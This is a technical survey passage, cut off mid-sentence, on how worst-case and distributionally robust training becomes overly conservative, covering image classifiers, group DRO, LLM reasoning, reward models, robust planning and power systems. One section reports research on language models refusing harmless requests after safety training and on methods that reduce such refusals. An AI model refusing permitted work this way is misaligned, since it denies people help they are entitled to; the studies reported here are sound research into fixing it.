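Here $p_\theta(x)$ is the set of probabilities the classifier gives to the possible labels, and $D$ measures how far two such sets differ. The first term is ordinary training on clean images. The second does not use the correct label and penalises only changes in the output. With $\beta=0$ the method is ordinary training. A very large $\beta$ pushes the classifier towards giving every image the same probabilities, which no attack can change but which are useless for classification.

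TRADES won the final round of a 2018 competition on adversarial vision, but leaves the choice of $\beta$ to the user. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows how much this kind of choice matters by varying the trade-off parameter of a different method on CIFAR-10. At the low end of the range, clean accuracy was almost the same as in ordinary training, but robustness was much lower. An intermediate setting kept clean accuracy above 85 per cent and accuracy under attack above 50 per cent.

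Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, call adversarial training "overly conservative" and relax it by asking a classifier to withstand most changes to an image instead of all of them. For each image, they replace the maximum loss with the value-at-risk of the loss over random changes. Their algorithm needs considerably less computation than adversarial training, and they report a better balance between average and worst-case performance on three image datasets.

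In the construction with 10,000 weak features, random shifts of up to 0.06 nearly cancel in the average. For 99.8 per cent of examples, the classifier that uses only the weak features is therefore right under at least 99 per cent of the shifts. It meets the relaxed requirement with hardly any loss of clean accuracy, but an adversary who chooses the shift still defeats it almost every time. Probabilistic robustness therefore suits camera noise or bad weather, but it does not protect against an opponent who searches for the rare shifts that cause errors.

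### Subgroups in large networks

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, lets the adversary choose among groups of the data instead of altering pixels. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) tests it on groups chosen to expose shortcuts. In the Waterbirds test, a network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds appear against water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land, so a network can do well on average by relying on the background. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the task is to classify hair colour, and the smallest group is blond men, with 1,387 of 162,770 training images. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" can wrongly suggest a contradiction.

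With standard settings, group DRO made almost no difference on two of the three tests. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 41.1 per cent for both average-case training and group DRO, and on MultiNLI it was 65.7 and 66.4. The networks fitted nearly every training example, so every group's training loss was close to zero and the adversary had nothing to choose between. The failure appeared only on new images, where the network did far worse on the rare group than on the others. (On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy did rise, from 60.0 to 76.9 per cent, although the paper's text reports no improvement.)

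Sagawa and colleagues then applied a penalty on large parameter values that was 1,000 to 10,000 times the usual strength. The networks could no longer fit every training example, so fitting one group better could mean fitting another worse, and the choice of objective began to matter. On CelebA, average-case training now classified only 40.4 per cent of its worst group's training examples correctly, compared with 93.4 per cent for group DRO. On new images the figures were 37.8 and 86.7 per cent. The penalty alone did not help the rare groups. Under average-case training, it cut worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0 to 21.3 per cent. Stopping training early had much the same effect as the penalty, and on MultiNLI only early stopping helped.

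The final comparison tuned every method separately and added a learner trained on examples from every group equally often. Each cell gives mean accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, in per cent.

| Data | Average-case | Equal sampling of groups | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0, 63.7 | 95.1, 88.0 | 93.5, 91.4 |
| CelebA | 94.9, 47.8 | 92.9, 83.3 | 92.9, 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 82.8, 66.4 | 81.2, 64.8 | 81.4, 77.7 |

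The TR-MAML experiments on alphabets did not include equal sampling as a control. On Waterbirds, equal sampling accounts for 24.3 of the 27.7 points that group DRO gained in the worst group, and on CelebA for 35.5 of 41.1. Most of the benefit on these two datasets came from showing the network rare groups more often, which requires no adversary. On MultiNLI, however, equal sampling overemphasised the rare group and did worse than ordinary training on both measures, while group DRO, which responds to losses instead of group sizes, gained 11.3 points.

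Group DRO lowered mean accuracy by between 1.4 and 3.5 points, a small loss by the standards of adversarial training. A shift in use that someone might realistically expect would be enough to give it the higher mean accuracy. If a share of use moves to the group that the average-trained network handles worst, and the rest keeps the training mix, group DRO is ahead once that share exceeds about 5 per cent on CelebA and about 11 per cent on the other two tests.

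Here too, the last few points of protection lowered average performance. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, replacing average-case training with group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 21.3 to 84.6 per cent and mean accuracy from 95.7 to 96.6 per cent. Sagawa and colleagues then added a term $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant. They did this because accuracy drops more between training and new data for small groups. The change raised worst-group accuracy by a further 5.9 points and lowered the mean by 2.9 points. Setting $C$ too high improved accuracy on the small groups but reduced it on the large ones.

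### When reweighting returns the ordinary classifier

Worst-case training can also have no effect when the network is too small to fit all the training examples. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, studied an adversary that reweights individual examples but must stay within a set distance of the training distribution. They judged classifiers by error rate, counting each mistake as 1 and each correct answer as 0.

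Such an adversary can only move weight from correct answers to mistakes. If it may at most double the weight of any example, a classifier with 10 per cent errors ends up with 20 per cent, and one with 15 per cent ends up with 30 per cent, so the classifier with fewer ordinary errors also has fewer in the worst case. Hu and colleagues proved that classifiers keep the same ranking under a wide family of limits, except that they can tie once the adversary pushes their error to 100 per cent. Minimising the worst-case error therefore gives the classifier that is best for the training distribution. They call this "too pessimistic", although the resulting classifier is no more cautious than an ordinary one.

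Real training uses a smooth loss instead of the error rate, which makes the problem slightly worse. Hu and colleagues showed that, for a classifier with a single output score, the solution of the reweighted problem also solves an ordinary training problem with a steeper loss, which penalizes large errors more heavily. A steeper loss makes the classifier sensitive to outliers without making it robust to a change in the data. In all 12 comparisons with linear classifiers, reweighting single examples gave a higher ordinary error than average-case training, and in nine it also gave a higher error under the worst permitted mix of groups.

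Their remedy was to make the adversary reweight whole groups, which contain both mistakes and correct answers, so that the ranking can change. On Adult, a dataset about people's incomes, with the two classes as groups, ordinary error rose from 15.3 to 18.7 per cent, while error under the worst mix of groups fell from 30.4 to 19.1 per cent. On Satimage, a set of satellite image data with no exotic rare cases, ordinary error rose from 25.2 to 32.2 per cent, but the worst-mix error barely changed, at 39.5 and 39.6 per cent.

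### Reasoning in language models

Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) applied the group idea to mathematics problems in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*. Their baseline, GRPO, has the model attempt each problem several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the problem's average. They grouped problems by how often the model had recently solved them, and an adversary used softmax weights (a softened maximum) to give more weight to groups with a high loss. The table compares three sizes of the Qwen3 model, in billions of parameters. The mean is the unweighted average of six benchmark scores, five in mathematics and one in science.

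| Model size | Mean accuracy, GRPO | Mean accuracy, reweighted | At least one of eight attempts right, GRPO | At least one right, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 25.8 | 29.7 | 50.7 | 55.7 |
| 4 | 38.0 | 43.6 | 56.3 | 63.7 |
| 8 | 43.6 | 46.9 | 62.0 | 67.6 |

In a separate small test on the MATH benchmark, the worst group's accuracy was 33.9 per cent with GRPO, 37.7 with a simpler form of group DRO and 39.6 with this method. Panaganti and colleagues give no mean accuracy for that test, so we can't tell whether the gain came with a lower mean. In the main results it did not, since the mean rose along with everything else.

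One reason is that average-case training still left much room for improvement. The model learns nothing more from a problem it always solves, and moving effort elsewhere speeds up learning, as it did in the face-detection experiment of Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler. Another reason is that this adversary didn't behave like a worst-case one. Early in training, it favoured problems that were more solvable than the typical problem in the data, not the ones that the model never solved. The loss it follows helps explain this. When every attempt at a problem fails, all the attempts get the same reward, and the part of the loss that depends on reward is zero. These hopeless problems would dominate a strict maximum, but they have almost no effect on this adversary.

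### Learning from preferences

In *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025) trained reward models, which score a language model's answers. These models learn from pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked the better one. An adversary reweights the pairs in each batch and can move up to a share $\rho$ of the total weight. At $\rho=1$ it can put all the weight on the worst pair. The table shows average accuracy over five runs, in per cent, on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two answers.

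| $\rho$ | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 96.5 | 45.0 | 81.0 | 66.8 | 72.3 |
| 0.2 | 97.1 | 42.5 | 80.9 | 71.4 | 72.9 |
| 0.4 | 87.2 | 33.5 | 71.2 | 52.1 | 61.0 |
| 1.0 | 60.6 | 32.3 | 48.2 | 44.7 | 46.4 |

A little robustness improved reasoning and left the mean about the same. Full worst-case training reduced the model to roughly chance performance. Hard chat, the weakest category, got worse at every setting. The adversary chose among single pairs rather than groups, so it didn't target that category.

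This is close to the situation that Hu and colleagues analysed, because choosing the better of two answers is a classification problem and the adversary can pick out individual examples, including mislabelled ones. Training also became erratic, with the standard error of the mean score growing from 0.4 points at $\rho=0$ to 8.7 at $\rho=1$. Mandal and colleagues separately report a single run at $\rho=1$ that scored at least 70.9 per cent on every part of the reasoning category, where the five-run average was 44.7, so training only that model would not have revealed the collapse.

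The same adversary did less harm in direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. Accuracy on data like the training data rose steadily, from 60.9 per cent with ordinary training to 64.5 at $\rho=1$. On unfamiliar data, accuracy on HHH Alignment rose from 69.2 to 70.6 at $\rho=0.8$ and then fell to 64.5 at $\rho=1$, while accuracy on MT-Bench peaked at $\rho=0.4$. A large $\rho$ therefore does not always ruin accuracy, but the best setting on unfamiliar data was below the full worst case each time.

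### Refusing harmless requests

Safety training can make a language model overcautious. Developers typically train a model on harmful requests paired with refusals, and the model then also refuses some harmless requests. This training is one-sided in a similar way to min-max training, though it is seldom min-max in the strict sense. A single harmful answer counts heavily, while a needless refusal may count for little.

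*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces the refusal of harmless requests to cues in the training requests. A harmful request also contains harmless wording, and the model learns to refuse in response to either. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) gives the example "Where can I shoot a good photo?", which shares the verb "shoot" with requests about violence. In terms of the 100-task example, two tasks with different right answers compete because the learner can't tell them apart.

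If that diagnosis is right, a model that distinguishes requests better should be able to refuse fewer harmless ones without becoming less safe. Kim and Kim trained a model on explanations of why a request is harmful, leaving out the stock phrases of refusal, and found that false refusals fell while safety stayed comparable. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) also reduced needless refusals, but did so by using part of the model's reasoning as an adversary. That part earns reward for exploring an unsafe response, and the part that writes the answer earns reward for staying safe. The exploration helped the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Training with an adversary therefore doesn't have to make a learner more cautious if the learner can use the adversary to resolve an ambiguity.

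In *Please refuse to answer me!*, Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found that when a model wrongly refuses, words that would begin a proper answer are still among its candidates for the next word. Their method, which requires no retraining, compares the model's output with and without an extreme safety instruction and uses the difference to correct the probability of refusing. Across five sets of test requests, it cut the refusal rate for harmless requests by 10.35 per cent on average, and the refusal rate for malicious requests rose by 0.13 per cent. By the second test for conservatism, at least the harmless-request refusals that the method removed were waste, like learner B's extra loss, because the model could drop them without becoming less safe.

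The figure measures how many needless refusals a repair removed, which may differ from how many safety training had added. It also comes from requests chosen to be confusing. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) describes two widely used benchmarks, XSTest and OR-Bench, as sets of harmless requests in risky-sounding language. Refusal rates on such requests will be well above those in ordinary use, where few people ask anything that sounds dangerous.

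## Limiting which cases the adversary may choose

In the experiment by Mandal and colleagues, reward models kept their accuracy when the adversary could move a fifth of the weight, but their accuracy fell to roughly chance when the adversary could move all of it. The most direct remedy for over-conservatism, then, is to keep the maximum in the objective but shrink the uncertainty set. Operations researchers first developed this idea for planning problems with uncertain numbers.

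### A budget for bad luck

Take a planner who chooses quantities $x_1,\dots,x_n$ under a limit such as $\sum_j a_j x_j \le b$, where each coefficient $a_j$ may differ from its estimate $\bar a_j$ by up to $\hat a_j$. Soyster (1973), in *Convex Programming with Set-Inclusive Constraints and Applications to Inexact Linear Programming*, required the plan to respect the limit for everything in a given set of possible coefficients. If each coefficient has its own range, this amounts to giving all of them their worst values at once:

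$$\sum_j \bar a_j x_j + \sum_j \hat a_j |x_j| \le b.$$

Bertsimas and Sim (2004), in *The Price of Robustness*, let the adversary push at most $\Gamma$ coefficients to their worst values:

$$\sum_j \bar a_j x_j + \max_{S:\,|S|\le\Gamma}\;\sum_{j\in S} \hat a_j |x_j| \le b.$$

The budget of uncertainty, $\Gamma$, limits how many coefficients the adversary may change, and the adversary picks the set $S$ of coefficients that does the most damage. With $\Gamma=0$ the planner trusts the estimates, and with $\Gamma=n$ the rule is Soyster's. If $\Gamma$ is fractional, one further coefficient may move part of the way to its worst value.

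A small budget protects against far more than $\Gamma$ errors, because errors in different directions partly cancel. If the coefficients vary independently and symmetrically around their estimates, the chance that the plan breaks the limit is at most

$$e^{-\Gamma^2/(2n)}.$$

For a fixed level of safety, $\Gamma$ therefore grows only with the square root of $n$, so it must be about three times as large when there are ten times as many coefficients.

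Bertsimas and Sim tried this on a knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable selection of items under a weight limit. They used 200 items with estimated weights of 20 to 29, each possibly wrong by 10 per cent, and a limit of 4,000. Ignoring the uncertainty gave a selection worth 5,592. Full protection lowered that to 5,283, a loss of 5.5 per cent. With $\Gamma=36.8$ the value was 5,506, a loss of 1.54 per cent, and the chance of exceeding the limit was at most 0.57 per cent. (The formula above gives a looser bound of 3.4 per cent.) The loss in value is the "price of robustness". Almost three quarters of the loss under full protection comes from removing that last risk of at most 0.57 per cent.

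The bound depends heavily on the weights varying independently. If damp weather makes every item 10 per cent heavier, the selection with $\Gamma=36.8$ is too heavy, so its chance of failure is at least the chance of damp weather. The bound also counts coefficients that the plan never uses. With 200 items, a 1 per cent target requires $\Gamma\approx 43$ under the simple formula, so a plan that packs only 30 of them gets Soyster's full protection.

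### When every state goes wrong at once

Reinforcement learning has a version of Soyster's problem. A Markov decision process describes an agent's surroundings as a set of states and gives the probabilities of the next state for each state and action. In a robust Markov decision process, an adversary picks those probabilities from an uncertainty set. Researchers usually assume that this set is rectangular, meaning that the adversary's choice in one state doesn't limit its choice in another. *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (2024) objects that this lets the worst case occur in every state at once, which rarely happens in practice.

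For example, a robot might have a choice between a direct route through ten doors and a 25-minute detour without doors. Each door takes one minute, or five if it jams. A rectangular set lets the adversary jam all ten doors, so the direct route takes 50 minutes in the worst case and the robot takes the detour. If each door jams independently 5 per cent of the time, the direct route takes 12 minutes on average, and the chance that all ten jam is about one in ten trillion.

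Researchers accept rectangular sets because they make the problem solvable by letting the agent work out the worst case one state at a time. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that the general problem is NP-hard even for convex uncertainty sets, so no known method solves every large instance efficiently.

One partial repair couples the actions within a state. The sets in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) have the form

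$$\sum_a d_a(p_{sa},\bar p_{sa}) \le \kappa,$$

where $p_{sa}$ is the adversary's choice of probabilities after action $a$ in state $s$, $\bar p_{sa}$ is the estimate, and $d_a$ measures the distance between them. All the actions in a state share the budget $\kappa$. The paper reports that such sets limit conservatism and typically lead to better policies, for example when the set comes from data. The best policy may have to choose its actions at random, however. An agent that always takes the same action lets the adversary spend the whole budget on it. This repair does nothing for the robot, since each of its ten doors is a separate state with a budget of its own.

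*Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (Mannor, Mebel and Xu, 2012) couples the states themselves by limiting how many may deviate from their estimates. If at most two doors can jam, the direct route takes at most 18 minutes, so the robot chooses it. The chance that more than two jam is 1.2 per cent.

How hard it is to compute the best policy under this limit depends on what the agent can see. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) turns the problem into a game in which both players know how many deviations remain. This requires a copy of each state for each possible number of remaining deviations, which enlarges the problem only modestly. In the copy with none remaining, the adversary has to use the estimated probabilities. But *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* proves that for its general problem, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a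 policy within any fixed factor of the best, unless P = NP.

### Staying close to a base distribution

A learner with a list of tasks can limit its adversary by how far the adversary's weights $q$ stray from a base distribution $p$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a common measure of the gap:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_i q_i\log\frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as the adversary piles weight on tasks to which $p$ gives little. The trainer can require $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\le\varepsilon$ or subtract a penalty from the adversary's score. For a suitable $\eta$ the two have the same solution. In the penalty form, the adversary maximises

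$$\sum_i q_i\ell_i-\frac1\eta\sum_i q_i\log\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

subject to the weights summing to one. Setting the derivative with respect to $q_i$ equal to a common constant $\nu$ gives

$$\ell_i-\frac1\eta\Big(\log\frac{q_i}{p_i}+1\Big)=\nu,\qquad\text{so}\qquad q_i=\frac{p_i\,e^{\eta\ell_i}}{\sum_j p_j\,e^{\eta\ell_j}}.$$

A task with base weight $p_i$ and loss $\ell_i$ gets a weight proportional to $p_i e^{\eta\ell_i}$. At $\eta=0$ the weights equal the base weights and training is average-case. As $\eta\to\infty$, all the weight moves to the worst task. Substituting the weights back into the score gives $\frac1\eta\log\sum_i p_i e^{\eta\ell_i}$. This is Lin and colleagues' smooth maximum with $\mu=1/\eta$ and base weights added.

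The table shows the adversary's weights for three tasks with losses of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, first with equal base weights and then with the third task's base weight at 1 per cent.

| $\eta$ | Weights from an equal base | Weights from a base of 0.495, 0.495, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.495, 0.495, 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.231, 0.255, 0.514 | 0.465, 0.514, 0.021 |
| 5 | 0.017, 0.029, 0.954 | 0.267, 0.439, 0.294 |
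| 10 | 0.000, 0.001, 0.999 | 0.016, 0.043, 0.942 |

With $\eta=5$, the hard task gets 95 per cent of the weight when the base distribution is equal and 29 per cent under the second base distribution. Rarity therefore affects the weights only if the base distribution reflects the real frequencies. Many methods start from equal weights, either because no better estimates are available or because the tasks matter equally, so their adversary treats a rare task like any other.

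The 99-to-1 example shows how much the base distribution matters. With the real frequencies and $\eta=10$, the learner again settles at $w\approx0.31$. If the odd task comes up once in a million uses, $w$ falls to about 0.016 at the same $\eta$, while min-max training would still give 0.5. But if the base distribution gives ordinary and odd tasks half the weight each, $w$ is 0.5 at every $\eta$, including zero. Limiting the adversary cannot help in that case, because the base distribution is already the least favourable one.

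A fixed penalty and a fixed radius also treat rare tasks differently. If losses lie between 0 and 1, a fixed $\eta$ keeps every task's weight below $e^\eta$ times its base weight, or about 148 times at $\eta=5$. A fixed radius sets no such limit. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the adversary can raise a task's weight from 1 per cent to about 8 per cent, or from one in a million to about 1.2 per cent, which is about 12,000 times its base weight. A fixed penalty is therefore safer for a trainer worried about giving extremely rare tasks too much weight.

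### Mixing the mean and the worst case

A blunter compromise adds the two objectives together:

$$\min_\theta\;\Big[(1-\lambda)\sum_i p_i\ell_i(\theta)+\lambda\max_i\ell_i(\theta)\Big].$$

Another way to limit the adversary is to let it reassign only a share $\lambda$ of the weight and keep the rest at the ordinary frequencies. In *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization*, Kurtz and van Parys (2026) mention a related approach by Chassein and Goerigk (2016), who treat the cost under the prediction and the worst-case cost as competing goals and find the best combinations of the two. Michel, Ruder and Yogatama (2021) study the same balance for learners with many tasks in *Balancing Average and Worst-Case Accuracy in Multitask Learning*.

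The weight $\lambda$ is easier to interpret than $\eta$ because it is the share of use that the trainer fears might fall on the worst task. But the worst task always gets a weight of at least $\lambda$, however rare it is. With $\lambda=0.05$, the learner in the 99-to-1 example outputs 0.06, which is reasonable. In the one-in-a-million version it still outputs 0.05, and its mean loss is about 2,500 times the lowest possible. That is a hundredth of the mean loss under min-max training, but the objective still barely accounts for how rare the task is.

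### Sampling hard tasks more often

Corrado and colleagues used the KL weights in a reinforcement learning method called DRATS (Distributionally Robust Adaptive Task Sampling). One agent has to master several tasks, and it is given a label identifying the current one. DRATS replaces the loss with the gap between the agent's return on a task and a target return, usually the best seen so far. It scales each gap so that 0 means the agent has reached the target and 1 means it does no better than random behaviour. After each round of training, it moves the sampling probabilities towards the KL weights for those gaps, with an equal base weight for every task. In the main experiments, every task kept at least a quarter of the probability it would have under equal sampling.

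The weights determine which tasks the agent practises. Most worst-case methods instead collect equal data from all tasks and multiply each task's loss by its weight. In a test with four small mazes, weighting the losses this way led to slower learning than sampling equally without weights. The harder mazes needed more data for an accurate gradient, in a ratio of roughly 1 : 1.5 : 2 : 4 from easiest to hardest, and giving the same few attempts larger weights doesn't add data.

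The main experiments used three sets of tasks:

- MuJoCo6 has six simulated bodies that must learn to move, among them a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid.
- MT10 has ten tasks for a robot arm, such as opening a window or putting a peg into a hole.
- MT50 has fifty tasks for the same arm.

Corrado and colleagues compared DRATS with equal sampling and with three rules for choosing tasks. One favours tasks on which the agent's return is changing fastest, and another favours those on which its predictions of future reward are least accurate. Under the third, "hard first", the agent practises the unsolved tasks with the lowest returns and moves on from a task once it passes a set threshold.

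DRATS had the highest mean return on all three sets, and the gain came from the hardest tasks. On MuJoCo6, across 20 runs, it was the only method to solve both the ant and the humanoid. It gave the ant between 40 and 70 per cent of the practice for the first 50 million steps, while the other methods gave it less and made no progress. On MT10, the methods differed most on three tasks: picking up and placing an object, pushing one, and inserting the peg. DRATS needed only 6 million steps to pass the final returns of equal sampling on these tasks. On MT50, it gave hard tasks such as disassembling an object two to three times as much practice as the other methods did, and got much higher returns on them. The rules that chose tasks by progress or prediction error did no better than equal sampling on the hard tasks, because both tended to favour easier ones.

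Hard first often collapsed because it abruptly cut practice on a task once the task counted as solved. The agent's performance then dropped sharply and it had to learn the task again, so the learning curves rose and fell repeatedly. This is a slightly different form of the instability of a strict maximum, and it supports spreading the weight. It is weaker evidence against the original hard-first method, which stored old experience and kept training on it. Corrado and colleagues used a training algorithm that discards old data, which makes forgetting more likely. They tried to make the comparison fair by choosing the thresholds from DRATS's own learning curves and letting a forgotten task return to the list.

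The derivation makes the KL limit's contribution to the steadiness look clearer than it is. The MT10 experiments used $\eta=8$. If one task has a gap of 1 and the other nine have a gap of 0, the KL weights give the unsolved task 99.7 per cent of the practice. The minimum share for each task then reduces this to 77.5 per cent, so in such extreme cases the minimum share restricts the weights more than the KL limit does. On MT50, with $\eta=3$, a single unsolved task would get about 29 per cent, and the KL limit is the main restriction. In the mazes, results were nearly the same for any $\eta$ from 2 to 16, but larger values concentrated too much practice on the hardest maze.

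DRATS raised both the mean and the worst return, so these tests show no trade-off between them. The task label lets the agent behave differently on each task, and average-case training had left the hard tasks unsolved. The tests also did not involve rare tasks, since every task counted equally in the mean.

### Inflated odds in power planning

*On Over-Conservatism under Low-Probability Extreme Events* (Shen, Su and colleagues, 2026) studies how much wind, solar and storage capacity to build when a long spell of calm, dark weather could cause blackouts. Planners in this field often limit the adversary by the Wasserstein distance, which multiplies each amount of probability moved by how far it moves. Shen and colleagues attribute the excessive caution of such plans to the probability that the adversary assigns to extreme events.

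In their small example, demand for power is 1, 1.5, 2 or 4 units, with probabilities of 35, 34, 30 and 1 per cent. The adversary has a radius of 0.15 and uses all of it by moving 7.5 per cent of the probability from a demand of 2 to a demand of 4, a distance of 2. This raises the probability of the extreme event to 8.5 per cent, and the planner triples the additional capacity from 0.5 to 1.5 units, the most allowed. The event's original probability of 1 per cent doesn't affect how much of the radius this move uses. If it had been one in a million, the adversary could still have raised it to 7.5 per cent.

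Shen and colleagues therefore measure distance by a weighted sum of the Wasserstein distance and the KL divergence, which does respond to relative changes:

$$(1-\beta)\,W(q,p)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\le\rho.$$

With $\beta=0.97$, they report that the probability of the extreme event rises only to 4.8 per cent. The example overstates the method's benefit, because the distribution they report lies just 0.04 from the data by the new measure. A radius is meaningful only for the distance it is measured in, and under the new measure an adversary with the original radius of 0.15 could have raised the event's probability to about 10 per cent, more than under the Wasserstein distance alone.

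The larger tests avoid this problem by setting both radii at the same statistical confidence level. On a model network with five nodes and ten years of weather and demand data, the extreme scenario had a probability of 2.2 per cent. The Wasserstein adversary raised this to 15 per cent, and the new adversary raised it to 7.5 per cent. The table compares the two plans, with the last two rows measured on later data not used in planning.

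| | Wasserstein only | With the KL term |
|---|---|---|
| Storage built (MWh) | 55.5 | 27.7 |
| Cost on normal days (million yuan per day) | 0.160 | 0.146 |
| Demand unmet on extreme days (MWh per day) | 166.4 | 165.2 |

The second plan was 8.5 per cent cheaper on normal days and left slightly less demand unmet on extreme ones. Because the second plan did better on both measures, the Wasserstein plan counts as overly conservative under the second test. The evidence comes from one small network and one split of the data, and the difference in unmet demand is below 1 per cent. The second plan's worst-case cost in the planning model was also 13.8 per cent lower, but this is little evidence of a better plan, because a weaker adversary can be expected to lower that cost.

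On a network with 118 nodes, the adversary inflated the extreme event 22-fold without the KL term and 4.5-fold with it. The calculation took about an hour instead of 22 minutes. Shen and colleagues did not report later costs or blackouts for that network.

The method represents every day in the extreme group by the most severe one, which makes the base distribution pessimistic even before the adversary acts. The KL term limits pessimism, because it stops the adversary from using any scenario that has zero probability under the base distribution. The adversary therefore cannot choose a storm worse than every representative scenario, however large the radius.

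### Several radii at once

Kurtz and van Parys try to avoid committing to a single radius. They consider predictions from machine-learning models, which are usually good but have no reliable error bound. A radius that covers every possible error would make the plan useless, and a smaller one might not cover the error that occurs.

Their method compares a decision $x$ with what a planner who knew the right radius could have achieved. Let $P_\gamma$ be the uncertainty set with radius $\gamma$ and $f(x,p)$ the cost of $x$ when the uncertain quantity turns out to be $p$. The adversarial regret is

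$$A(x,\gamma)=\max_{p\in P_\gamma} f(x,p)-\min_{x'}\max_{p\in P_\gamma} f(x',p).$$

GARO finds the decision $x$ with the smallest $\alpha$ for which the regret $A(x,\gamma)$ is at most $\alpha\,\phi(\gamma)$ at every radius $\gamma$ in a chosen range. The function $\phi$ sets how much regret is acceptable at each radius. With $\phi=1$ the limit is an absolute amount, and the main alternative is a percentage of the best achievable worst-case cost.

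In the 99-to-1 example, let $\gamma$ be the share of weight that the adversary may reassign, from none to all. The absolute version gives $w=0.38$, and its loss is at most 0.136 above the best possible at any $\gamma$. Average-case training can exceed the best possible loss by 0.73, and min-max training by 0.24. The percentage version gives $w=0.15$, with a loss at most 2.9 times the best possible. Because the two versions give such different answers, GARO still requires a choice, but of $\phi$ instead of a radius. Choosing $\phi$ may be easier, since it means deciding how much extra loss is tolerable rather than how wrong the prediction is. A large $\alpha$ is also a useful sign that no single decision does well at every radius.

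Kurtz and van Parys tested GARO on a problem of choosing among 50 items with uncertain costs to meet a requirement at the lowest cost. They used 25 combinations of problems and data sets, each with 5,000 simulated observations, and held out a fifth of the data for testing. With normally distributed costs, most versions of GARO gave better combinations of mean and worst-case cost than ordinary robust optimisation. When items with larger mean costs had smaller variances, some versions had a lower mean cost than the plan based only on average costs. With heavy-tailed costs, the versions with the lowest mean costs had higher worst-case costs than most of the rival methods. GARO took about six seconds, compared with one second for most of the other methods.

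### Choosing the radius

All these methods require someone to choose a number, whether $\Gamma$, $\varepsilon$, $\eta$, $\lambda$ or the range of radii for GARO. The most common approach is to choose a radius statistically, so that the set contains the true distribution with a probability of, say, 95 per cent. Shen and colleagues repeatedly resample their data, measure how far each new sample lies from the original data, and use the distance that 95 per cent of the samples stay within.

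Gotoh and colleagues object that such a confidence level has nothing to do with the decision at hand, and they cite examples in which levels of 90 to 99 per cent led to high costs on new data. In Kurtz and van Parys's knapsack tests of ordinary robust optimisation, the radii that balanced mean and worst-case cost well were at most about an eighth of the radius that covered 99 per cent of the training data. The sets with these smaller radii contained no training points. With 50 uncertain costs, almost every observation is far from the average in at least some of them, so a set around the average can contain no data and still improve the plan. But the formal guarantee applies only inside the set, and these sets contained none of the test cases either.

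Trainers can instead try several radii and keep the one with the lowest loss on held-out data. This bases the choice on performance, but held-out data usually come from the same source as the training data. They therefore show how much protection raises the loss when the data don't shift, but very little about how much it would help if they did. Gotoh and colleagues add that any improvement in expected loss from a worst-case method is likely to be small, so choosing the radius by lowest loss alone ignores the reason for using such a method. They would choose the radius from their curve of expected loss against sensitivity.

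The planner can instead name an acceptable cost and look for the decision that stays closest to it as the prediction gets worse. Kurtz and van Parys prove that, under common conditions, this is ordinary robust optimisation with a radius that the planner never sees. In their warehouse-siting example, accepting a cost 4 per cent above the minimum was the same as choosing a radius of 0.1.

Too large a radius brings back the losses of full worst-case training. If the radius is too small, the actual loss can exceed the reported "worst case", and the planner may not notice. Suppose a trainer has 10,000 records of the 100 equally common tasks and sets a KL radius at 95 per cent confidence. A standard approximation gives $\varepsilon\approx0.006$, which lets the adversary raise the odd task's share from 1 to 2.3 per cent. The learner then outputs 0.023, and its mean loss is at most 0.022 for any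 task mix within the radius. If the odd task then makes up 10 per cent of use, the mean loss is 0.096, more than four times the reported worst case.

Collecting more records makes this worse. With a million records, the same rule lets the odd task rise only to 1.1 per cent, because the radius reflects how precisely the data estimate the old mix of tasks. Covering a rise to 10 per cent takes a radius of about 0.14, more than 20 times what the rule gives for 10,000 records. Records from several years or several groups of users would be a better guide to the radius needed, since they show how far the mix has moved before.

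## Training on the hardest part of each batch

Training usually draws a small batch of tasks at each step anyway, so a trainer can update on only the hardest tasks in the batch. Choosing a fraction, such as the hardest half, caps how far a task's weight can rise above its frequency. For most people, this limit is also easier to understand than a KL radius of 0.1.

### The worst of K draws

The simplest rule is to draw $K$ tasks according to their frequencies, measure the loss on each, and update the parameters using only the task with the largest loss. On average, these updates follow the gradient of the expected largest loss among $K$ random draws, which is a milder objective than the true maximum. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler's warning about small batches applies here because the updates don't follow the gradient of the true maximum.

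Rank the tasks from easiest to hardest and let $Q(u)$ be the loss at quantile $u$, so that a share $u$ of the tasks is easier. The largest of $K$ draws lies below quantile $u$ only if all $K$ draws do, which has probability $u^K$. Differentiating gives the weight at each quantile, and the objective is

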